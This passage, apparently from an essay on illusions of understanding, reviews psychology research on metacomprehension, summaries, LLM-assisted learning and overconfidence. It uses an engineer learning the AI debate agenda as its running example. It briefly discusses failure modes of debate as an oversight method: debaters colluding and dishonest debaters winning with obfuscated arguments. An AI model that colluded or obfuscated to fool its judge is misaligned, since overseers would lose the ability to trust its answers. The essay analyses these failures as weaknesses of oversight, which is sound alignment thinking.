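Meyers's thesis concludes with a compromise, that trying to explain something both shows people gaps in their knowledge of it and temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. Part of the evidence comes from people's written explanations, which Meyers scored with ChatGPT. The more people's first rating of their understanding exceeded the quality of their explanation, the more they lowered that rating afterwards, but only for the thing they had explained, as one would expect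 if people notice particular gaps.

The general feeling of ignorance is harder to explain. In an unpublished paper that Meyers and colleagues discuss, Roeder and Nelson found that explaining how to boil an egg lowered people's ratings of their understanding of other things about as much as explaining a helicopter did. Most people can explain how to boil an egg, so failing to explain something can't be the whole reason. But when Meyers added common procedures to his own experiment, the illusion disappeared, and it isn't clear why.

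For the engineer, this means that a fall in her rating is a poor guide to what she is missing. Suppose she tries to explain debate, gets stuck, and then feels less sure about interpretability too. She may be right to feel less sure, but she hasn't learned anything about interpretability. To find a gap, she has to look at the explanation she wrote and see where it breaks off. The feeling may not last either. In *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, people were overrating themselves again a week later to some extent, even on devices they had already tried to explain. (Whether explaining a policy or an agenda also makes people's opinions about it more moderate is a separate question.)

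### Whether people misread the question

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suspected that much of the illusion comes from the wording of the first question. If you're asked how well you understand a zipper, you may think about what it does and how to use it. When the experimenter then asks you to explain how it works, you realise that you hadn't been rating your knowledge of its mechanics.

In one experiment, 83 undergraduates rated their understanding of 15 objects and later explained how a zipper and an air pump work. Some rated how well they understood each object in general, as in the original experiment, while the others rated how well they understood its physical and mechanical workings. With the more precise question, the illusion of understanding disappeared for the air pump and shrank for the zipper.

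Meyers and colleagues' results suggest that defining understanding precisely removes only some of the overrating. Their second experiment told people that understanding meant being able to say how each step causes the next, "in one continuous chain from start to finish". People initially rated their understanding at about 3.5 on average, compared with 3.99 for the same six devices in the first experiment, which gave no such definition. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people. Even with this definition, people who then explained something lowered their ratings more than those who copied text.

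This could mean that the illusion comes partly from vague questions, but nearly all questions about understanding are vague outside the laboratory. People ask the engineer whether she "gets" debate, not how well she knows the steps by which it produces correct verdicts, and she may honestly answer about what debate is for rather than how it works.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also tried to improve people's explanations. Before explaining, some students listed things similar to a zipper and how each differed from it. Comparing cases had helped beginners notice deeper features in other experiments, such as the one with paintings, but here the explanations stayed shallow and the ratings fell further. The students had given their first ratings before making the comparisons, so the comparisons can't have inflated those ratings. They probably made the students judge themselves more harshly afterwards.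 Comparing debate with interpretability may help a newcomer see how they differ without helping her explain either one.

### Whether scientists have the illusion too

Ylikoski thinks that scientists are also prone to this illusion, partly because they have the same minds as everyone else and get little training in judging explanations. Journals give detailed rules for reporting data and methods but none for explanations, which are often vague and left to the discussion section. Unlike Rozenblit and Keil's participants, scientists working at the edge of what is known have no expert's explanation to compare with their own.

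Scientists also rely heavily on one another. A scientist who wants to know how well her field understands something has to judge colleagues whose work she can't fully assess and who have reasons to sound sure of themselves. Keil (2010) similarly doubts that scientists differ much from laypeople here, and thinks science works largely because people can depend on what others understand.

One mistake Ylikoski describes is that a scientist may work hard to master a theory and then confuse understanding the theory with understanding the thing it is about. This applies well to debate, which has a mathematical version where perfectly skilled debaters argue before a judge with limited computing power. Someone could understand this theory well enough to follow every line of the proof and still have no idea whether, in practice, tired human judges can resist a slick argument.

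Ylikoski also notes that scientists mostly have to decide which ideas to work on, so they have to guess how fruitful an idea will be. No one can spell out what a theory will look like in the future, which makes it easy to overrate how well one can judge it. People choosing a research agenda in alignment have to make the same kind of guess.

His case is largely an argument by analogy, and he says he found little research that tested it on scientists. *Understanding, fast and shallow* provides some more direct evidence, citing studies that found the illusion in expert adults as well as novices. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, questions whether scientists in general suffer from it. Heck argues that every explanation is incomplete, and that scientists who treat their explanations as provisional and try to refute them will be aware of that. This seems right, since an incomplete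 explanation is only an illusion if the person giving it thinks it is more complete than it is. But a scientist can agree that all explanations are provisional and still overrate her own.

### Explaining debate step by step

The engineer could test herself by writing out how debate is supposed to make a judge's verdict reliable, starting with an example that has an easy answer.

Suppose a company has 1,024 receipts, and a judge has time to look at only one. One AI system says they add up to £500,000, and another says this is wrong. The judge asks the first system for two subtotals, one for each half of the pile, which have to add up to £500,000. If the total is wrong, at least one of the subtotals must be wrong too. The second system points to a wrong one, and the first has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds only one receipt is left, and the judge can catch the false total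 by checking it, despite being unable to add up the whole pile.

The general version needs more steps. An asterisk marks the steps that a one-page summary tends to leave out or mention only as a caveat.

1. Two AI systems give different answers to a question that the judge can't settle alone.
2. The developers reward each system for winning the judge's verdict, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.
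3. \* Each debater has to commit itself to an answer and to the claims that support it, and can't quietly change them later.
4. \* If an answer is false, at least one of the claims supporting it is also false.
5. \* The other debater is able to find that claim.
6. The debaters then argue about the disputed claim, breaking it into smaller ones until they reach something simple enough for the judge to check.
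7. \* The judge usually gets this last check right, and the debaters can't learn to exploit the cases where the judge gets it wrong.
8. \* Training makes both debaters good enough that a false answer reliably loses.
9. Giving the true answer is then the best way to win, so the judge can trust the verdict after checking only a small part of the argument.

With only the unmarked steps, the explanation sounds complete. Two systems compete, they expose each other's mistakes, the argument gets simpler, and the truth wins. An account like this would lead someone to give herself a 5 out of 7. BlueDot's short article is better because it includes warnings, such as the one about collusion. But a reader can remember the warnings without knowing which step each problem would break. Collusion would break step 2, because the debaters would no longer gain by exposing each other's mistakes.

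The receipts example makes step 4 look easier than it is. If a total is wrong, a subtotal has to be wrong. But suppose the question is whether a new drug will still seem safe in ten years. Every claim in its favour could be true and the answer could still be false, because the evidence only makes safety likely. The judge would then have to decide how strongly the claims support the answer, as well as whether they are true.

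A good way to test the engineer's understanding of step 5 is to ask who wins if the dishonest debater gives a thousand-step argument and the honest debater is sure the conclusion is false but can't tell which step is wrong. The false answer may well win, because the honest debater can't give the judge a small claim to check. Researchers call this the problem of obfuscated arguments. It can't happen with the receipts, because the second system can add up any part of the pile. Someone who knows debate only as "each AI exposes the other's false claims" would have no reason to expect this problem.

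She can't tell from the 76% result she remembers whether the other 24% went wrong because a debater missed a false claim, because the judge misjudged one, or for some other reason.

A person who gets stuck explaining a zipper can look up the answer. If the engineer gets stuck on step 3, she can do the same, because the reason for making debaters commit themselves is well understood. If she gets stuck on step 5, 7 or 8, she may find that nobody yet knows whether the step will hold for systems much more capable than their judges. So whenever she gets stuck, she has to find out whether specialists know the answer or are still working on it.

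## Why a clear summary feels understood

If the engineer says she more or less understands debate, she is probably going by how the reading felt. The article was short and clear, she never got stuck, and she could remember the main idea afterwards. Psychologists call a reader's judgement of how well she understood a text "metacomprehension". After about four decades of experiments, they have found that this judgement is only loosely related to how well the reader does on a test.

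### What readers go by

Readers can't inspect their own understanding directly, although it often feels as if they can. The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes the feeling of understanding as an inference. Readers judge how well they have understood a text from cues such as how familiar the subject seems, how interesting they find it, and how much comes to mind when they think back on it. They also tend to take fluency, the felt ease of reading or thinking about something, as a sign of understanding.

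These cues are often useful. A page of dense algebra feels hard to most people, and most don't understand it. But Koriat (1998) argues that people get an illusion of knowing when how easily something comes to mind doesn't indicate whether it is accurate. The comparison between a debate judge and a jury comes to mind easily even if the engineer can't explain how the judge would spot a false claim.

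The feeling of ease also comes largely from the wording, but a test of understanding is about what the wording describes. In *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts* (Wiley, George and Griffin, 2025), students read textbook excerpts of about 950 words and then answered questions that required some inference. One question was which weather would be best for anchovies, a cold-water fish, off Peru. The excerpt, on the climate pattern El Niño, never mentions anchovies, so students had to work out the answer from separate statements about water temperature, rain and air pressure. A student could remember all of those statements and still be unable to answer.

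*Metacognitive accuracy and metacognition* cites evidence that readers' judgement of whether they could explain a text predicts their performance better than their judgement of its quality does. Finding an article well written is therefore a poor reason for the engineer to think she has understood it. Familiarity with the topic may be a poor reason too. In *ReLay* (2026), which tested 50 people on plain-language summaries, those who knew the topic better tended to understand less, possibly because they were overconfident. This could easily be chance, since the researchers looked at several characteristics of a small group without correcting for multiple comparisons.

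### Contradictions that readers were looking for

*The illusion of knowing* (Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein, 1982) tested whether readers notice when a text contradicts itself. Ninety-four psychology students each read three short texts, on the Black Death, currency devaluation and politics in the media, and were told to look for contradictions. In two of the texts, the last two sentences contradicted each other. After each text, the students rated how well they had understood it, from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues counted an illusion of knowing when a student missed the contradiction and still gave a 3 or a 4.

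In the text on politics, one sentence says that voters keep changing their minds about parties and candidates. In the first version, the next sentence tries to explain "this stability" in their opinions. In the second, it says that confusion may put people off politics, "thus stabilizing political opinions". The word "this" should make a reader check which stability the writer means. The second version presents the stability as new information, so the reader may just add it to what she has already read. Half of the students read only the paragraph with the contradiction, and the other half read two introductory paragraphs first.

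The table shows how many students in each group of 47 had an illusion of knowing:

| Length of text | Contradiction refers back ("this stability") | Contradiction presented as new ("thus stabilizing") |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 3 | 7 |
| Three paragraphs | 11 | 24 |

When the text had three paragraphs and presented the contradiction as new information, 29 of the 47 students missed it. Of those 29, 24 said they had understood the text, as did 16 of the 18 students who found the contradiction. The ratings therefore did little to distinguish students who had noticed it from those who hadn't.

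A student who missed one contradiction may have understood everything else, so a rating of 3 was sometimes reasonable. The students also did well with a single paragraph when the contradiction referred back. But the task was easier than most reading, since the students knew to look for contradictions and the contradictory sentences were next to each other. In an earlier, unpublished study, Glenberg and colleagues gave students a 1,600-word text without warning them of a contradiction. A statement near the end contradicted something the students could have inferred from the rest. Almost all of them were fairly or very certain they had understood that passage.

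Glenberg and colleagues think that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong. An unfamiliar technical term or a statement that conflicts with what they remember can alert them. This assumption takes almost no effort and works well enough for familiar subjects, but in a new subject, readers may know too little to notice a problem. Removing the jargon from an alignment paper therefore makes it easier to read, but also removes one of the signals that would have alerted a newcomer that she didn't understand it.

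### Ten readings ranked by felt understanding

In most later experiments, people read several texts, rate how well they understood each one, and take a test on each. The experimenter calculates the correlation between each person's ratings and test scores. This correlation measures relative accuracy, which is how well a reader can tell which texts she understood better than others. A correlation of 1 means ratings and scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Unlike bias, relative accuracy doesn't show whether someone overestimates herself.

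*How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts* (Prinz, Golke and Wittwer, 2020) found an average correlation of 0.24 between learners' judgments of their comprehension and their actual comprehension across 94 studies. A larger meta-analysis, *Mind the Gap Between Comprehension and Metacomprehension* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), covered 115 studies with more than 15,000 students. *Judgments of Learning Following Retrieval Practice Produce Minimal Reactivity Effect on Learning* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, describes the 2022 result as barely better than a coin toss.

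To see what 0.24 means in practice, suppose the engineer reads ten articles, each on a different agenda, and ranks them by how well she feels she understood them. Ten articles make 45 pairs. If she ranked them at random, she would put 22 or 23 of those pairs in the right order on average. Many experimenters use a correlation called gamma:

gamma = share of pairs in the right order − share of pairs in the wrong order

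With a gamma of 0.24, she puts 62% of the pairs in the right order, or about 28 of the 45. Others use the more common Pearson correlation. If ratings and scores both follow a bell curve, a Pearson correlation of 0.24 means about 26 correct pairs. Either way, her ranking is only a few pairs better than a random one.

She might use the ranking to decide what to reread. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the article she feels she understood least will be the one she actually understood least about 18% of the time, compared with 10% for an article picked at random.

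These figures probably understate slightly how well readers judge their own understanding. Many of the tests are short (Wiley and colleagues asked five questions per text), so they measure understanding only roughly, and even a perfect judge wouldn't reach a correlation of 1. One review of the field, *Metacomprehension*, argues that the usual method may itself lower accuracy, and reports that people can do much better under a different one. But someone who finishes a week's reading and asks herself how much of it she understood is doing something fairly close to the usual method.

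Knowing more about a field may not help either. Glenberg and Epstein, in *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, had students with varying amounts of coursework in physics or music theory read 16 texts from both fields. The students' confidence was a good guide to their performance across the two fields, but within a field, those with more expertise were worse at telling which texts they had understood. Perhaps they went by how good they thought they were at physics, which is the same for every physics text. Similarly, the engineer might correctly expect to understand an article on neural networks better than one on liability law, but be unable to tell which of two neural network articles she understood better.

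Making a text seem easier only sometimes leads readers to overrate their understanding. Wiley and colleagues reviewed experiments on pictures, which might make a difficult process seem easier to follow than it is. Adding six illustrations to a short text on lightning raised both readers' ratings of their understanding and their test scores, so they were no more overconfident. Brain images raised the ratings for a text about depression, but bar graphs with the same information did not. Several studies with longer texts found no effect on confidence. But in Wiley and colleagues' own experiment, students were particularly bad at telling which texts they had understood when only some had pictures. Course readings vary in many more ways, including length, style and whether the author has a good analogy.

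### Easy texts and the need for an expert

If an easy text makes people feel they have understood a subject, they may feel less need to ask anyone about it. Lisa Scharrer and colleagues call this the easiness effect. They first reported it in 2012, using texts they had made easier or harder. In *When Science Becomes Too Easy* (2017), they asked laypeople to judge claims in real articles, some written for the public and some for experts.

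After reading the popular articles, people agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their judgements. According to Times Higher Education's *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, they also trusted their own judgement more and were less inclined to consult someone more knowledgeable. Scharrer and colleagues suggest that a simplified text may make people feel they already have a fairly complete picture.

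The 2017 study drew a lot of criticism. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objects that the study had only 73 participants. The blogger telescoper (2017) thinks the real problem is that scientists simplify badly and leave out the uncertainties. If so, a text could be easy to read and still make readers suitably cautious. Neylon, in *Transmission and mediation of knowledge*, says some of the hostility came from the study's premise that specialists are the best judges of scientific claims.

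The comparison is also hard to interpret, because the popular articles may have made people too sure of themselves or the expert articles may have made them unusually unsure. Someone who can't follow an article has no reason to agree with it and good reason to want help. Agreeing with a claim also isn't a mistake if the claim is true and the article gives good reasons for it. The study is reasonable evidence that people want less help after reading easy texts than after hard ones, but weaker evidence that easy texts make their judgements worse.

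The engineer read only easy texts, and she probably would have felt little need to check her verdict with a specialist. A specialist could have told her which assumptions the short article left out, even if specialists disagree about whether those assumptions will hold.

### Learning from a language model's summary

Newcomers can also ask a chatbot to explain the difference between debate and interpretability and get a few smooth paragraphs in seconds. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, ran seven experiments on this kind of learning with 10,462 people in total. Participants learned about a topic from either a language model or ordinary web search, then wrote advice about it. They could search or ask follow-up questions for as long as they liked.

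Melumad reports in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that the people who used a language model put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the advice based on a language model less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

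Melumad and Yun think this happens because people who search the web have to find, compare and combine sources themselves, whereas a language model does most of that for them. They predicted that the difference would appear even when both groups got the same core facts, and their results supported that prediction.

But the people who used a language model also felt that they had learned less, so the experiments don't show an illusion of understanding. If anything, people's feelings matched the quality of what they wrote. They could still have overrated themselves. Each person normally used only one tool, and someone who felt she had learned less than the searchers felt they had could still think she knew more than she did. The advice is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since people may not bother to write down all they know. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower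 knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. It adds that people with a personal stake might behave differently, and someone choosing a research career has such a stake.

*More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more engaged with their work but did worse on a test than students who studied in the usual ways. This looks like an illusion of understanding. In another experiment the paper describes, people who did online research with ChatGPT found it less mentally demanding than people who used a search engine, but seemed to engage with it less deeply.

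Newer publications are divided. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) groups Melumad and Yun's paper with other experiments that found language models convenient but also found risks of over-reliance and shallow learning. But *The calculator analogy* describes four large meta-analyses from 2025 that mostly found positive effects of language models on learning. The meta-analyses covered the models' use in education generally, not just reading summaries.

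The review *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content* is more relevant because it covers experiments on machine-written summaries. In one, readers of digital stories did better on a test when the stories came with summaries. In another, summaries of a video improved people's scores on a test taken immediately afterwards.

These results may conflict less than they seem to. In both of those experiments, people had a summary in addition to the story or video. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research on AI and psychology, describes a study in which people read an AI-generated summary instead of the original. Those who were already good at comprehension understood the material less accurately, perhaps because the summary left out important details. Language models may therefore help newcomers who keep the original text open beside the summary, but be riskier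 for those who never open it. This is only a guess, because none of the experiments here directly compares these two ways of using a summary.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a paper tests three versions of debate. Two make no difference. The third raises judges' accuracy from 60% to 68%, but only on questions where the judge can check quotations from a document, not on mathematics problems. The researchers doubt that even this gain would hold with more persuasive debaters.

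A summary might reduce all of this to "researchers found that debate helps people judge AI systems' answers more accurately". That is true, but it leaves out the failed versions, the condition about quotations, the modest size of the gain and the researchers' doubts. Its reader could easily think that debate works for any question. She might still like debate if she knew the details, but probably as a method for checking claims about documents.

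*KnowledgeGain* (2026) gives examples of similar losses in science news written by language models. The articles were usually on the right topic, but some left out negative findings or the mechanism behind a result, or didn't explain what the numbers meant. This left some questions hard or impossible for readers to answer from the article alone. Language models also tend to state findings more broadly than their sources do. Human writers have the same problem whenever space is short, and a 600-word introduction to debate can't include every experiment.

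The reader is unlikely to notice what a summary leaves out. A contradiction leaves two sentences that don't fit together, and many of Glenberg and colleagues' students missed it even when they were searching. When a writer omits a condition, the remaining sentences still fit together, so nothing alerts the reader. She will notice that a summary doesn't give the size of an effect only if she expects one. Novices often don't, whereas an experienced researcher has read hundreds of papers and knows roughly what they contain. Failed attempts and conditions also tend to be the tedious part of a paper, so cutting them makes the text easier to read, which may make a novice feel that she understands the subject better.

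Reminding herself that it's only a summary may not be enough. In *First Impressions* (2026), people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews mostly said they trusted the reviews more. Yet the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as they ranked it that way. Choosing between products or services is rather different from learning about a field, but the result suggests that someone can be sceptical of a summary and still underestimate its influence on her.

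### Why newcomers need summaries anyway

Without a summary of an agenda, most newcomers would read nothing about it at all. If a beginner needs three hours for a technical paper, reading one paper on each of ten agendas would take her 30 hours, as long as BlueDot's entire technical course. She might not learn much from them, either. With a difficult paper, she could easily tell that she was lost, but knowing this only helps if she can do something about it, and she may give up after two pages. Short texts also let her compare several agendas at once, as the students did with the mixed paintings.

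Researchers depend on summaries too, and read abstracts to decide which papers to open. But they can usually go on to find the part of a paper they need.

The short article about debate was therefore probably worth the few minutes the engineer spent on it. She learned that the agenda exists, roughly how it is supposed to work and some ways it could fail, which is enough to decide whether to read the original paper. To compare debate with interpretability, she would also need to know when each method works and how well, and she would have to read the experiments to find that out.

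## Confidence and accuracy in the first stages of learning

If the engineer reads the experiments on debate, she will know more about it than she learned from the short article, and she will probably also feel surer of her opinion. Psychologists have tracked people's confidence and accuracy in the early stages of learning a task, and in several experiments confidence grew faster.

### The beginner's bubble

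*Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, reports six studies. In four of them, people learned an unfamiliar task, such as diagnosing "zombie diseases" from physical symptoms. Sanchez and Dunning had made up the diseases, so nobody had experience with them. The symptoms were helpful but imperfect clues, as Dunning and a co-author explain in *Skeptics say "do your own research." It's not that simple* (2022), an essay reposted by Hot Air. Even an ideal doctor would sometimes have been wrong.

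Park (2021), in *The Evolution of Cognitive Biases in Human Learning*, describes the procedure in this paper and a 2020 follow-up. Participants judged 60 cases in a row. For each case, they chose an answer, estimated the probability that it was correct, and immediately found out whether it was.

Beginners in Sanchez and Dunning's study weren't overconfident at first. After a few cases, their confidence rose sharply while their accuracy improved only slowly. Sanchez and Dunning call this surge in confidence the beginner's bubble. Confidence then levelled off for a while as accuracy kept improving, then began to rise again.

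Park describes the middle phase as a fall in confidence rather than a pause. He also notes that overconfidence kept growing afterwards instead of shrinking to zero, even though people had been learning from their mistakes throughout. The same pattern appeared in a version of the study that paid people for accuracy, so carelessness probably doesn't explain it.

### Theories built from a few cases

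Sanchez and Dunning attribute the bubble to the theories people formed about the task. They examined people's answers and their ideas about how to approach it, and found that these ideas were bold and full of errors after only a few cases. Later cases contradicted some of the ideas and led people to refine the rest, which would explain why confidence stopped rising for a time.

It is easy to see how a few cases could mislead someone. Suppose a trainee has seen four patients, two sick and two healthy, and has recorded eight symptoms that have nothing to do with the disease. Each patient has a 50% chance of having each symptom. The chance that a given symptom separates the sick from the healthy perfectly is 1 in 8:

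- 1/16 that both sick patients have it and neither healthy patient does
- 1/16 that both healthy patients have it and neither sick patient does

With eight useless symptoms, the trainee should expect one to look like a perfect test early on. After 12 patients, six of each, the chance that any of the eight still looks perfect is only about 1 in 256, but by then she may have been using her test confidently for some time.

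Park questions this explanation because the confidence curves looked almost the same in every version of the task, even though people did better in some versions than in others and so got different feedback. If people were testing their theories against the cases, those who were wrong more often should have lost more confidence. Park thinks confidence depended mainly on how many cases people had seen. People might still have formed theories, at about the same speed whatever the task, but the similar curves suggest that later corrections affected confidence less than Sanchez and Dunning believe.

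Other experiments suggest that feedback matters more. In a University of California, Berkeley study reported by ZME Science, people's certainty while learning depended mostly on their most recent feedback. If so, a few lucky diagnoses in a row could be enough to start a bubble of overconfidence.

Not everyone who learns from noisy evidence becomes overconfident. In *The Sense of Confidence during Probabilistic Learning*, Meyniel, Schlunegger and Dehaene (2015) had people watch or listen to a sequence of two stimuli and estimate how likely one was to follow the other. The probabilities changed from time to time, but people's confidence was a good guide to the accuracy of their estimates. This task may have left less room for theorising than diagnosing a disease does, because people had to track how often something happened rather than decide which of several symptoms matter and how to combine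 them.

### Financial knowledge at different ages

In their other two studies, Sanchez and Dunning looked for a similar pattern outside the laboratory. They compared how much adults of different ages thought they knew about money with how much they actually knew. Self-ratings rose steeply among young adults, levelled off, and rose again in late adulthood. Actual knowledge rose slowly and steadily with age.

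This age comparison is weaker evidence for the bubble than the diagnosis task, because the 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds were different people. They grew up with different kinds of pensions and mortgages, and the study didn't track how any one person's confidence changed. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) found little evidence that overestimating oneself, or thinking oneself better than others, is correlated with age. It did find that people became more certain of their judgements with age, but only when they were asked in some ways. A correlation can miss a curve that rises, flattens and rises again, so both papers could be right.

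### More information about one case

In a much older experiment, Stuart Oskamp gave participants more and more information about one patient, instead of a new patient each time as in the diagnosis task.

In *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Oskamp asked 32 people, eight of them clinical psychologists and the rest psychology students, to read about a real young man in four instalments. After each instalment they answered the same 25 questions about his personality, attitudes and behaviour, and said how confident they were in each answer. Every question had five options, so guessing would have got 20% right.

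| Instalments read | Answers correct | Average confidence | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 33.2% | +7.2 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 39.2% | +16.2 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 46.0% | +17.6 |
| 4 | 27.8% | 52.8% | +25.0 |

Accuracy barely changed, while confidence rose by almost 20 points. By the end, the readers thought they were getting more than half the answers right but were getting just over a quarter. This was only one patient, and his history may not have contained the answers, but in that case the readers should have noticed that it wasn't helping them.

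Later research found much the same with other material. Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008) gave college football fans statistics about games in several batches and asked for a prediction after each batch, and confidence again rose more than accuracy. The short review in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* also concludes that extra information tends to increase overconfidence more than accuracy.

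One possible reason is that people use their early impressions to interpret what they read later. *When deciding creates overconfidence* examined entrepreneurs who received information about a business opportunity piece by piece and had to accept or reject it. Once they leaned one way, they distorted the next piece of information to fit. This made them more confident, which led them to distort the piece after that. They became overconfident whether they accepted the venture or rejected it.

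The engineer could do this with alignment agendas. If she already liked debate before reading the 76% result, she might have taken it as strong support, whereas a classmate who disliked debate might have noticed that the judges were wrong 24% of the time. Both would have become more confident, citing the same number. This is a guess, since the entrepreneurs were making a business decision and she was reading for a course.

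### The Dunning-Kruger effect

The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that, when people with different levels of skill take the same test at the same time, the least skilled overestimate themselves the most. People often use the name for a graph in which a beginner's confidence shoots up, collapses and slowly recovers. That graph shows one learner's confidence over time, so it is closer to the beginner's bubble, although confidence in the diagnosis task didn't collapse.

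In Justin Kruger and David Dunning's original 1999 paper, people in the bottom quarter thought, on average, that they had done better than 62% of the group. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) gives this figure and puts the overestimation at 50 points. It also takes the result to mean that the least capable students are the most confident, which doesn't follow. Someone at the 12th percentile who guesses the 62nd has made a bigger mistake than someone at the 88th who guesses the 75th, but she is still less confident.

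Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that unskilled people have a double burden. If you don't know the rules of grammar, you will write bad sentences and won't be able to tell that they're bad. This is plausible, but the same graph can appear when nobody has such a burden.

Suppose 1,000 people are equally skilled, and each would average 10 out of 20 on a certain kind of test. On any one test, some will score 7 through bad luck and others will score 13 through good luck. If everyone believes they are a little better than average and guesses 12, the people who scored 7 have overestimated their scores by 5, and the people who scored 13 have underestimated theirs by 1. Everyone is equally skilled and equally bad at judging their skill, but the low scorers appear to be both less skilled and worse at judging themselves. If they took a second test, both groups would average about 10, which statisticians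 call regression to the mean.

A test with no luck in it can produce the graph too, if people have only a vague idea of how good they are. Suppose their average guess follows this rule:

guessed percentile = 65 + 0.2 × (actual percentile − 50)

The 65 represents a general belief in being better than average. The 0.2, which is the same at every level of skill, means that better performers guess only slightly higher than worse ones.

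| Group | Actual percentile | Guessed percentile | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 12.5 | 57.5 | +45 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 62.5 | +25 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 72.5 | −15 |

This is roughly what Kruger and Dunning found. The limits of the scale exaggerate the pattern, because someone at the 5th percentile can underestimate their rank by at most 5 points but overestimate it by more than 90. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) use limits like these to explain Kruger and Dunning's graph.

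Everyone in the second example has poor self-knowledge, which would be a real psychological finding if it were true of actual people. The critics dispute a different claim, that unskilled people have less self-knowledge than others. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tested this claim in 2020 by comparing 929 people's ratings of their own intelligence with their scores on an intelligence test. If less able people know themselves less well, their self-ratings should be more scattered and follow their scores less closely than those of more able people. Gignac and Zajenkowski found little sign of either.

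*Skill and self-knowledge* measured people's skill with one set of trials and how far they misjudged their performance with another, so that bad luck on a single test wouldn't make someone look both unskilled and overconfident. Less skilled people still overestimated themselves more (the correlation between skill and error was about −0.4 for people's own scores and between −0.5 and −0.6 for their standing relative to others). But almost all of the effect came from differences in performance. Differences in how well people could judge their own performance contributed nothing noticeable, or worked slightly in the other direction. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* suggests that the effect may also vary by subject.

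Alternatively, the effect may be an instance of a more general pattern. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, and the same test is harder for someone with less skill, as *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) points out. The paper also cites a study in which weaker students overestimated their results more than stronger students did but were less confident in those estimates, so the weaker students seem to have had some idea that they might be wrong.

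Dunning isn't persuaded by the statistical criticism. In a talk published as Dunning and Patton (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, he replies that other researchers have examined the effect using established corrections for statistical noise. The best support for him probably comes from Rachel Jansen and colleagues, who in 2021 repeated the original grammar and logic tests with much larger groups. They compared two models of how a rational person would estimate her own score. A model in which everybody is equally good at telling whether an answer is right could produce much of the usual graph, but one in which low performers are worse at this fitted the data better.

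So the graph by itself is poor evidence for a double burden, though a smaller version of the effect may well be real in some subjects. Evidence about experts has a similar problem. The John Templeton Foundation's *The overconfidence game* describes experiments by Yuhan Han and Dunning on experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident than other people on average, but this could be because they got more answers right. Since bias is confidence minus accuracy, someone can reduce it by learning more about the subject without getting better at noticing her mistakes.

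These objections do little to weaken the evidence for the beginner's bubble. Regression to the mean can't produce the surge in confidence, because Sanchez and Dunning averaged everyone's confidence and accuracy at each stage of the task and didn't sort people by their scores.

Some evidence also suggests that overconfidence is greatest among people with moderate knowledge, which regression to the mean wouldn't predict. A researcher interviewed in Nautilus' *A little bit of science knowledge is a dangerous thing* found the largest gap between confidence and knowledge of science at intermediate levels, and no gap among people who knew least. In *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, average confidence rose above 50 out of 100 among people who got 3 of 12 answers right, and reached 80 among those who got 7. But both studies compared different people, so they don't show that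 any one person's confidence grew too fast as they learned.

### Learners whom nobody corrects

In the diagnosis task, people found out after every case whether they were right. The engineer read about several agendas, but nobody could tell her which of her opinions about them were correct. It isn't obvious whether this lack of feedback should reduce her overconfidence or prolong it.

In Dunning's experiments, participants had some real successes early on, which may have convinced them that their theories worked. A newcomer to AI alignment who reads an article about debate has no such successes, so if her confidence depends on them, it might not rise much.

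But other experiments suggest that people can become overconfident without them. Oskamp's readers never learned whether their answers were right, yet their confidence rose after every instalment, without the pause seen in the diagnosis task. *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence* describes two experiments in which people watched a video of a pilot landing a plane. An experienced commercial pilot called the video useless as instruction, but people who had watched it were more confident that they could land a plane themselves.

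The Learning Scientists' *"Blips" of Knowledge Reduce Accuracy and Increase Confidence* describes an experiment that is even closer to survey reading. Participants diagnosed illnesses from descriptions of symptoms. One group had no other information, another first briefly studied a sheet listing common illnesses and their typical symptoms, and a third could keep the sheet throughout. People who kept the sheet were the most accurate. Those who had only studied it briefly were less accurate than people who never saw it, and they were the most overconfident. They also felt less need to find out more about a patient's symptoms.

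Correction doesn't reliably eliminate overconfidence, either. The Association for Psychological Science's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?* reports a 2025 study of about 3,000 tournament chess players, whose public ratings are updated based on their results. On average, they still thought they were 89 points better than their rating. That is a substantial error, because a player 89 points stronger than her opponent can expect to score about 62%, counting a draw as half a win. The weakest players overestimated themselves the most. If players remain this overconfident after years of wins and losses, a lack of feedback can't explain all of a reader's overconfidence.

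Nobody appears to have tracked newcomers' confidence in their opinions about alignment agendas from week to week, so my best guess is an inference.

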